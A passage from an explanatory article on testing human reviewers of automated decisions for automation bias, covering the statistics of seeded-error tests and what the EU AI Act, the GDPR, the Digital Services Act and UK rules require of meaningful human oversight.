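This assumes that every decision is independent, as if 353 different people each judged one item. In practice, a careful reviewer catches most of the seeds and a careless one misses most of them, so a person's twentieth decision adds less information than the first. The usual correction multiplies the number of items by

1 + (items per reviewer − 1) × ρ

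where ρ is the correlation between decisions by the same reviewer. If each person judges 20 seeded errors and ρ is 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9. Each group then needs about 1,024 decisions, or 51 reviewers. If there are only ten reviewers in a group, no number of items will be enough, because their decisions can never be worth more than 10/ρ, or 100, independent ones.

A small organisation therefore can't learn from its own staff whether novices in general catch fewer errors than veterans. It can still find out whether its current reviewers catch more or fewer errors than they did last year, because comparing each person with their own earlier results removes most of the effect of differences between people.

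Seeding can also take too long. At a seeding rate of 1%, a moderator who handles 1,500 items a day will see 100 seeded items in about a week, but someone who assesses 20 cases a day would need 500 working days. For slow, careful work, it makes more sense to set aside an afternoon for a batch of old cases.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply these systems in a form that lets overseers "remain aware" that they may trust the output automatically or too much ("automation bias"). Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. When a remote biometric system identifies someone, two competent people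 must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most stand-alone systems, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 delayed them until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that a duty to support staff's AI literacy remains in force.

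Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, unless a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person consents. The European Commission has proposed a change that, according to the digital rights network EDRi (2026), would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that a draft compromise among member states appeared to drop the change.

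The Digital Services Act covers content moderation, which is not on the AI Act's high-risk list. Platforms can remove a post automatically, but they must let users challenge the decision free of charge for six months. Qualified staff must supervise the handling of these complaints, and platforms may not leave it to automated tools alone. Platforms can learn about wrongful removals from complaints with little extra effort. They learn much less about harmful material that the software missed, because someone has to notice it first.

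The digital rights group EFF recommends that companies regularly audit their automated systems for bias. These audits would show where the software goes wrong, but a company would still need to test whether its moderators catch those mistakes.

### Is a signature enough?

Under the GDPR, a decision can count as automated even if a person signs it. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender's choice depends heavily on it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, infer that a company could meet the AI Act's oversight rules and still breach Article 22 of the GDPR, because Article 22 turns on how far the machine's output determined the result. On this reading, a company gets weak legal protection from a reviewer who can overrule the machine but almost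 never does.

Since February 2026, the British rules on police data in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), as amended, have treated a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Some organisations seem to fall short of this standard. In a draft assessment of its new guidance, the UK's data regulator, ICO (2026), mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that the regulator had earlier looked at more than 30 employers and found that they often relied on recruitment tools without effective human oversight.

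Read literally, the AI Act requires providers only to make it possible for overseers to be aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will do no more than issue a notice about it, and the experiments with warnings and disclaimers give little reason to expect such a notice to work. The duty should also fall at least partly on the organisation that uses the system, because the provider designs the screen but the organisation decides how many items a reviewer must clear in an hour. The Act separately requires that organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but this requirement does not mention automation bias.

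Laux and Ruschemeier answer that the same article requires people to be able to oversee the system "effectively". They argue that courts and regulators should therefore expect providers and users to take measures that actually reduce automation bias, and that the technical standards still in preparation should refer to current research on how people work with AI. Their reading is the more sensible one, since a duty to be aware of a problem has little value if nothing changes as a result. But they are arguing about what the law should mean, and no court has yet confirmed their reading.

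Enforcement would be difficult on either reading. A single wrong decision can't prove automation bias, because careful reviewers also make mistakes, and for many decisions nobody knows the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely mainly on expert testimony, for example about time stamps showing how long reviewers spent on each item.

Seeded errors avoid both problems because they provide many decisions with known answers. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the "gold standard" could be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but doubt that lawmakers will demand anything so expensive for every high-risk system. For a large organisation, seeding a few hundred items a year seems a modest burden. A small one might have to pool its results with others that use the same software.

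Laux and Ruschemeier point out that providers may design their systems to make people doubt correct outputs, because the Act mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance. To show that its oversight works, an organisation should therefore report both how many of the system's wrong verdicts its reviewers caught and how many correct ones they overturned.
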